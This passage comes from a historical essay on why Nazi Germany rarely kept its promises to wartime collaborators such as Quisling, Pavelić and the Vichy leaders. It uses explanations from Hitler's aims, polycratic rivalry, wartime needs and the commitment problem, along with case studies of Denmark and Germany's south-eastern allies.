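Pavelić remained in Zagreb until 6 May, when Germany had almost no territory left to shelter him. He reached Austria, but British troops turned back most of the soldiers and civilians who followed him, and the Partisans killed many thousands of them. Pavelić hid in Austria and then in Rome, where Catholic clergy helped him, and sailed for Argentina in 1948. The British caught his former interior minister, Andrija Artuković, in Austria but released him, although they knew what he was accused of. Artuković then spent a year in Ireland under a false name.

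### Who escaped with German help

In the final days, the Germans helped collaborators mostly by flying them out. Laval travelled to Barcelona on a German air force plane, but Franco would not let him stay and sent him to Austria, where the Americans handed him over to the French. Abel Bonnard, Vichy's education minister, was on the same plane and received asylum in Spain. Léon Degrelle, the Walloon leader, flew from Oslo in a German bomber, crash-landed on a Spanish beach on 8 May and lived in Spain until 1994. Céline must have had German permission to travel to Denmark in March. A French court later sentenced him to a year in prison, and he returned to France in 1951.

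Déat hid in a monastery near Turin under a false name and died in Italy without standing trial in person. French firing squads shot Darnand and Luchaire.

| Leader | Last refuge | Outcome | German help in escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quisling | Oslo | Firing squad, October 1945 | None. He stayed in Norway |
| Mussert | The Hague | Firing squad, May 1946 | None. He stayed in the Netherlands |
| Laval | Spain | Firing squad, October 1945 | A flight to Barcelona |
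| Pétain | Switzerland | Death sentence, reduced to life imprisonment. Died in 1951 | Passage to Switzerland, at his own wish, so that he could stand trial |
| Brinon | Southern Germany | Firing squad, April 1947 | Shelter until April 1945 |
| Tiso | Austria and Bavaria | Hanging, April 1947 | Shelter in Austria for about a month |
| Pavelić | Argentina, then Spain | Died in Madrid in 1959 | Little or none after he left Zagreb |
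| Elias | Hirschegg | Death sentence, reduced to life imprisonment. Free from 1959 | Shelter at first, then detention |
| Van de Wiele | Germany | Death sentence, reduced to life imprisonment. Free from 1963 | Shelter and an office until the surrender |
| Mordrel | Argentina | Death sentence in his absence. Back in France by the early 1970s | Shelter in Germany, but none for the journey overseas |
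| Vlasov | Bohemia | Hanging in Moscow, August 1946 | None |

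## Why Germany did not keep its side: explanations from the 1940s to today

Few of the leaders who fled in 1945 had received the country, treaty or border they had asked Germany for, although their followers had usually been paid. The prosecutors at Nuremberg argued that Germany's real aim had been conquest from the start. Historians have largely confirmed this, but that aim does not explain why Germany reliably paid smaller rewards, such as the 7.50 guilders a Dutch bounty hunter received.

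### Hitler's aims

On 16 July 1941, three and a half weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Hitler met at his headquarters with Göring, Keitel, Rosenberg, Bormann and Hans Heinrich Lammers, the head of his chancellery. According to *Martin Bormann's Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler's Headquarters (July 16, 1941)*, he began by complaining that a Vichy newspaper had described the war in the east as Europe's war. He took this to mean that other countries expected a share of the gains.

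Hitler told the others to say nothing about Germany's aims. He considered declarations unnecessary, since Germany could do what it liked wherever it had power and could do nothing elsewhere. In public, Germans should present themselves as liberators who were only keeping order, but they would "never withdraw from these areas". The whole Baltic region, Galicia, the Crimea with a large hinterland and the Volga German colony would become Reich territory, and the Baku oil district would become a German military colony. Hitler said Germany should proceed as it had in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium, where it had also kept quiet about its aims.

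An American prosecutor introduced these minutes at Nuremberg on 17 December 1945. In the transcript that PHDN reproduces, he said that American counter-intelligence had captured them and that Bormann's initials were at the top of the first page.

On 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, Rosenberg wrote in his diary that Hitler had said the Greater Germanic Reich would come out of that day, just as Bismarck's empire had come out of the war of 1866. Hitler and his architect Albert Speer later planned a naval base near Trondheim with a new city for about 250,000 Germans. How the Dutch, Flemings, Norwegians and Danes would be governed was still undecided. Himmler's staff thought in terms of provinces, while Hitler sometimes spoke as if each people might keep its own leader.

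The plans for the east were more detailed and far more murderous. In April 1942 Erhard Wetzel, an official in Rosenberg's ministry, commented on the General Plan East, an SS scheme. It would have removed about 31 million people, including roughly 65 percent of western Ukrainians and 75 percent of Belarusians, to make room for German settlers.

Three historians used German records to argue that Germany's failure to keep its side was intentional. Alexander Dallin's *German Rule in Russia* (1957) described German leaders who wanted land and food from the Soviet Union, and so made political offers to its peoples late and mainly as a tactic. Eberhard Jäckel (1966) and Robert Paxton (1972) found much the same refusal to make real concessions in Hitler's dealings with Vichy, even though he had no plan to settle or absorb France as he did the east.

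This explanation accounts for most of the large refusals. It is strongest for Ukraine and the Baltic countries, where Hitler named the territories he meant to keep. The July minutes are weaker evidence for western Europe, because they prove that Germany concealed its aims there but do not show what those aims were.

Hitler's intentions also changed under pressure. At the same conference he ruled that only Germans could ever carry arms in the east, specifically excluding Cossacks and Ukrainians. By the end of 1942 a shortage of men had forced him to let non-Germans carry arms, but he still refused to grant statehood.

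Hitler's aims also cannot explain the smaller breaches. The SS broke its agreement with the Flemish Legion over chaplains and company officers, though no plan for a Greater Germanic Reich required it to.

### Rival offices

Franz Neumann, a German political scientist in American exile, argued in *Behemoth* (1942) that Nazi Germany hardly had a state in the usual sense. The party, the army, the civil service and big business each had their own power and bargained with one another. Martin Broszat developed a related account of Hitler's government in 1969, and historians came to call such a system "polycratic", meaning it had many centres of power.

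In the occupied countries, each German office tended to adopt a local client. Loock's *Quisling, Rosenberg und Terboven* (1970) describes how Rosenberg's office and the navy backed Quisling against the Reichskommissar in Norway. The army and the SS did much the same in Flanders. An official who encouraged his client strengthened his own position against rivals in Berlin, so he had little reason to admit that he could not deliver what he had promised. Sometimes he also overestimated what he could deliver.

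This explains much that intention alone does not, such as the Flemish Legion's agreement and the peace offer that Abetz probably invented. It also helps explain why petitioners kept hoping. When one office refused them, they could always suppose that an enemy there was responsible and that another office might overrule him.

But rivalry better explains why collaborators were hopeful than why Germany refused them. When a question about a country's future reached Hitler, he usually decided it himself, and usually against the petitioner. The officials who seemed most sympathetic were also working for him. Gibbons (1977) notes that Rosenberg began gathering his staff of Soviet experts in spring 1941 on Hitler's instructions. Hitler could have silenced Rosenberg or dismissed either Terboven or Quisling. He kept all three, probably because their quarrels left the decisions to him.

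*Building Dictatorships under Axis Rule* (Pinto and Adinolfi, 2025) collects studies of occupation regimes in Europe and Asia. In the concluding chapter, Adinolfi and Pinto find that Germany exported no single Nazi model. They describe overlapping authorities and a "window of opportunity" in which local conservatives and fascists competed to redesign their countries' institutions. According to Universidade Lusófona's summary of Pinto's research project, the occupier often watched this competition with relative indifference but sometimes intervened.

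Tiso could organise his party and Pavelić could choose his ministers largely because the German government did not much care how they did it. These freedoms mattered to the people who had them, but they are poor evidence that Germany would also have given up something it wanted for itself.

### What the war required

Almost any permanent settlement would have hurt Germany in some way while the fighting lasted. Hitler could not guarantee the French empire without disappointing Mussolini, and Franco wanted part of French Morocco. General Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, recorded in October 1940 that Hitler thought only a gigantic fraud could reconcile French, Italian and Spanish interests in Africa. Slovakia could not regain its southern districts unless Hungary lost them, and Croatia could not have Dalmatia while Italy was Germany's ally.

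Even where no ally objected, the needs of the war economy often stopped Germany from keeping its side of the bargain. An independent Ukraine would have had a claim on its own grain. A peace treaty with France would have ended the occupation payments and sent home about a million prisoners who were working in Germany. According to Adinolfi and Pinto, the pressures that kept the new regimes incomplete included the need for labour, industrial output and security, as well as rivalries within the Axis.

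On this view, German officials were not necessarily lying when they told petitioners to wait until the end of the war. This was the easiest answer because it let Germany keep the resources and avoid telling any ally that its claim had failed.

But the war also pushed Germany towards concessions. In February 1944 it agreed to nearly everything the Lithuanians asked for because it wanted their men, and Hitler made his promise to the Norwegians after Stalingrad. None of Germany's allies claimed Norway or the Netherlands. Germany wanted ports and money from both, but it could have had bases by treaty, as it did in Slovakia. The demands of the war explain the delay in France better than they explain Hitler's refusal to end the war with Norway.

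Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* (2008) combines these pressures and Hitler's aims in one account by comparing Germany with older empires. The British and French had also conquered for profit, but they often kept local elites loyal by leaving them some real power. Mazower argues that the Nazis had little to offer non-Germans because they saw politics as a struggle between races. In 1940 many Europeans were ready to accept a German-led continent, but Hitler did almost nothing with the opportunity.

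At the July conference, Hitler cited the British treatment of the Indian princes as a model. He concluded from it that soldiers must always secure the regime and that policy should never depend on particular individuals. This was an odd reading of a system that left hundreds of princes on their thrones, and it supports Mazower's argument.

### Helpers with nowhere to go

Sverre Hartmann called his 1959 study of Quisling *Fører uten folk*, "leader without a people". Henningsen takes up the phrase and argues that Quisling had no part in Hitler's strategic thinking because Hitler had noticed how few Norwegians supported Quisling.

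A collaborator with few followers had less to offer Germany, since he could not deliver a conscript army or a quiet population. He also had less to threaten it with. By 1942 Quisling could not have gone over to the exiled government, and without German troops he would have lost his office and probably his life. Germany could therefore break its promises to men like him and still expect them to keep collaborating.

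Collaborating parties became more dependent on German protection with each service they performed, because acts such as recruiting for the SS or helping to arrest Jews made them more enemies at home.

The Lithuanians show the reverse. They could hold back recruits before the agreement of 1944 and send them home once Germany broke it.

Still, popular support was not enough to secure much from Germany. Vichy began with a government that most of the French accepted, a fleet and an empire, but it obtained only the release of some prisoners and a temporary cut in its occupation payments. The OUN-B had a real following in Galicia and later fought the Germans, but it never got a state. The collaborators' weakness allowed Germany to refuse them without serious consequences, but its reasons for wanting to refuse must lie in its aims and needs.

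### The commitment problem

In the 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the ability to bind oneself is an advantage in bargaining. A company benefits when people can sue it, because otherwise nobody would lend it money. Schelling thought that two parties without a court might still trust each other if they divided a large bargain into small steps, because each would then have more to gain from the next exchange than from cheating on the present one.

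James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) applies this kind of reasoning to wars between states. In his example, one state is about to become stronger than its neighbour. Both would do better to agree on a division now and keep to it. But once the first state is stronger, it can demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to the old terms. The neighbour foresees this and may prefer to fight at once.

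In Fearon's model the neighbour attacks if

*δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, and *c* is the harm that fighting would do to the neighbour. The factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sides value the next period compared with this one. The bigger the expected shift in power, the harder it is to find a bargain the neighbour can accept.

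Fearon stresses that the situation itself creates the distrust, even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. In his example, Finland refused in 1939 to give Stalin a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The refusal helped bring on the Winter War, which neither side wanted.

For a collaborator, the expected shift in power was a German victory. He had to provide his soldiers or policemen during the war, and Germany would reward him afterwards, when it had no enemy left to fight and hardly needed him. No court could make Germany keep its promise. His equivalent of fighting at once was to withhold his help, which he could no longer do once he had given it.

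The same idea gives a simple rule for when Germany would pay. It keeps a promise as long as

*chance of losing the helper × value of his future help > cost of paying him*

The numbers in this example are invented. An occupier pays a local policeman 25 marks a week for work that would otherwise cost it 60 marks, so it gains 35 marks a week from employing him. If he quits, it needs four weeks to replace him and loses 140 marks. An unpaid policeman has an 80 percent chance of quitting.

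The occupier has also promised his party leader independence after victory. Granting it would cost the occupier ports, mines and labour worth 1,000 million marks. After the war, the leader's help is worth only 100 million, and there is a 30 percent chance that he will stop helping if the occupier breaks this promise.

| Invented figures | Policeman's weekly wage | Independence after victory |
|---|---|---|
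| Value of future help | 140 marks | 100 million marks |
| Chance of losing it | 80% | 30% |
| Expected loss from not paying | 112 marks | 30 million marks |
| Cost of paying | 25 marks | 1,000 million marks |
| Result | The occupier pays | The occupier does not pay |

Even if the leader were certain to withdraw his help, the occupier would lose only 100 million marks and would still keep the country. During the war, his help might be worth 600 million marks, with perhaps a one-in-two chance of losing it. The expected loss would then be 300 million marks, which is enough to justify keeping him hopeful but not granting him independence.

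The rule fits several of the cases well. Germany released prisoners to France in exchange for workers and gave Slovakia land for its help against Poland, at a time when it still wanted more from both countries. The men of the Flemish Legion had already signed their contracts, and De Clercq kept recruiting even though Germany had broken its promises.

Darlan seems to have understood that Germany might not keep its promises, since his supplementary protocol required Germany to make its concessions first. Hitler refused, and Darlan would not act before he did. Germany's lack of credibility therefore hurt Germany too, because it never got the base at Dakar that its navy badly wanted.

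The theory does not explain well why Hitler withheld promises for after the war. If he lost nothing by making them, he should have made them freely, but he put Mussert off for years and refused to promise the Latvians anything. His other motives probably account for this. A public promise to one country could have alarmed an ally or given other petitioners a text to quote, and Hitler told his colleagues in July 1941 that declarations only made Germany's path harder. Fearon treats each state as if it had a single, rational will, an assumption that fits Nazi Germany very poorly, though he accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics can matter too.

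The theory is most useful for judging Germans who may have meant their promises. Abetz, Strik-Strikfeldt or even Rosenberg might have wanted to reward the collaborators they worked with, but after a German victory each would have had to persuade a government that no longer had a reason to do so.

### Denmark

If Germany kept its word to collaborators whose help it could lose, Denmark should have done well, and it did for more than three years. *A Faustian Bargain* (Lund, 2016) describes a German offer in April 1940 to leave the Danish government in power if it could guarantee the safety of German troops. Germany had occupied the country for military reasons and had no plan for exploiting its economy.

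According to Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945*, Germany let Denmark keep its political institutions and its 1920 border, and still officially recognised it as an independent neutral state. The Danes held a parliamentary election in March 1943, in which the governing parties won more than 93 percent of the vote and the Danish Nazis won 2.1 percent.

Unlike Quisling, the Danish ministers had the public's obedience and could resign without depending on Germany for their lives. In return for their cooperation, Germany let their government stay in office, a concession it could not easily postpone because it had to be renewed every day.

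Denmark also made concessions to Germany. Its government allowed a volunteer corps to fight on the eastern front, joined the Anti-Comintern Pact and banned the Communist Party. Danish police detained many more communists than the Germans had asked for. EHRI's *Danish Reports* describe how ministers came to accept things they would have found unacceptable in April 1940. Schelling suggested that small steps can build trust, but here they also let Germany increase its demands gradually.

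In August 1943 strikes broke out in several Danish provincial towns. Werner Best demanded a ban on strikes and meetings, a night curfew and the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and stopped functioning on 29 August. By then it was less useful to Germany because it could no longer guarantee order, and accepting the demands would have lost it much of its support at home.

Danish historians disagree about how far food deliveries to Germany protected Denmark. Sigurd Jensen argued that they shielded the country from the occupier's worst political excesses. Lund (2013), in *The Wages of Collaboration*, finds that the deliveries peaked between 1943 and 1945, and estimates that Denmark supplied 14 percent of the food consumed in Germany's big cities. *Hitlers spisekammer*, an article based on a 2006 conference paper, rejects as a myth the idea that Germany could not do without Danish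 food.

The timing of deliveries in Lund's account matters more than the percentage for judging the government's leverage. If deliveries peaked after the government had gone, Germany did not need the government to get them. Farmers continued to sell because Germany paid well. The food may have given Germany a reason to treat the country gently, but the ministers could hardly have threatened to stop the deliveries.

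The Danish government's strength was that it saved Germany the trouble of ruling Denmark. While in office, it prevented the deportation of the Danish Jews. The Germans tried to deport them in October 1943, soon after the government left office, but caught only about 500. Some 7,000 escaped, mainly to Sweden.

Denmark might still have lost its independence if Germany had won. Hitler had named it among the countries where Germany was hiding its aims, and the planned Greater Germanic Reich included it.

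### Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria

Germany's south-eastern allies had armies, governments and, in Romania's case, oil, and they could change sides. Germany gave them more land than it gave any collaborator, though almost all of it belonged to other countries.

| Country | Gained | Lost while Germany was dominant | Result after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Southern Slovakia and Carpatho-Ukraine, 1938–39; northern Transylvania, 1940; parts of Yugoslavia, 1941 | No territory, but German troops occupied the country in March 1944 | Lost all these gains |
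| Romania | Bessarabia and northern Bukovina back from the Soviet Union, 1941; the administration of Transnistria | Those two provinces to the Soviet Union, northern Transylvania to Hungary and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria, all in 1940 | Got northern Transylvania back, but not the other losses of 1940 |
| Bulgaria | Southern Dobruja, 1940; most of Yugoslav Macedonia and part of northern Greece, 1941 | None | Kept southern Dobruja |

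Romania's oil did not prevent it from losing territory in 1940. When Stalin demanded Bessarabia that June, Germany still had a pact with him. According to the American journalist William Shirer, a panicked Ribbentrop had Romania advised to give in. The Germans were relieved that the Soviets had not taken the whole country, with its oil and food. In August Germany and Italy gave northern Transylvania to Hungary, partly to prevent a war that would have endangered the oilfields, and guaranteed Romania's remaining territory.

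Transylvania then became the best example of how Germany could benefit from an unsettled border. Hungary wanted to keep its share and Romania wanted it back, so each had a reason to impress Hitler with the troops it sent against the Soviet Union. They also kept soldiers at home to watch each other. Hitler could not have satisfied one without losing the other's goodwill, and by leaving both uncertain he got troops from each.

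Bulgaria got the most favorable terms. It let German troops cross its territory to attack Greece and Yugoslavia and received most of the land it wanted within weeks, but it never sent an army against the Soviet Union. Even so, Germany treated the Macedonian and Greek districts as territory that Bulgaria administered, and left their final status to the peace settlement.

These governments could also refuse. In 1942 Romania declined to hand over the Jews of its core provinces, although it had already killed a very large number of Jews in the east on its own initiative. In March 1943 Bulgaria handed over more than 11,000 Jews from its new territories but not those of Bulgaria proper. Hungary refused until German troops arrived. Hungarian officials then did most of the work of deporting about 437,000 Jews in eight weeks in the spring and summer of 1944.

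Threatening to leave the alliance gave a government limited leverage, because Germany could occupy the country first. It did this in Hungary after finding out that the government was seeking terms with the Allies. Romania managed to change sides in August 1944, as the Red Army broke through, and the Allies then rewarded it with the Transylvanian land that Germany had taken away.

Fighting beside Germany did not earn its allies much trust. Finnish and Romanian soldiers were attacking the Soviet Union alongside the Germans in the week of the July 1941 conference. At the conference, Hitler said that relations with Romania were good for now but that nobody could know the future, so Germany should draw its frontiers accordingly. Bormann also recorded that Germany should prepare "with great caution" to annex Finland as a federated state.

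### Promises that never fell due

Germany lost, so nobody can prove that it would have broken the promises it made for after a victory. Quisling was still waiting for the condition in Hitler's message of September 1943 to be met. A defender of such bargains could add that Hitler sometimes changed his mind, and that a victorious Germany might have found it cheaper to run Europe through friendly governments than to garrison all of it.

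That possibility is most plausible for France, Slovakia and Croatia. Hitler never decided where the French border would run. Germany had already learned in Slovakia that a dependent government could deliver goods and soldiers while requiring little from Germany, although some SS planners wanted to destroy the Slovaks as a nation.

Germany's intentions elsewhere are much clearer from the surviving plans. In October 1940 Hitler decided to Germanise the Czechs completely, while a Czech government under President Emil Hácha was still cooperating in Prague. In July 1944, after four years of Flemish help, he told officials that he wanted to keep Belgium permanently. Germany would hardly have planned the city near Trondheim if it had been about to give Norway back control of its coast. It also planned to remove most of the western Ukrainians, which was incompatible with the state that Bandera and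 Melnyk had asked for.

Plans are weaker evidence than actions, and many German plans were never carried out. But these plans fit Germany's incentives. After a victory, Germany would have held the land, needed its collaborators less and faced no one who could make it keep its promises. It would have kept them only if Hitler had become more generous when he no longer gained anything by it.
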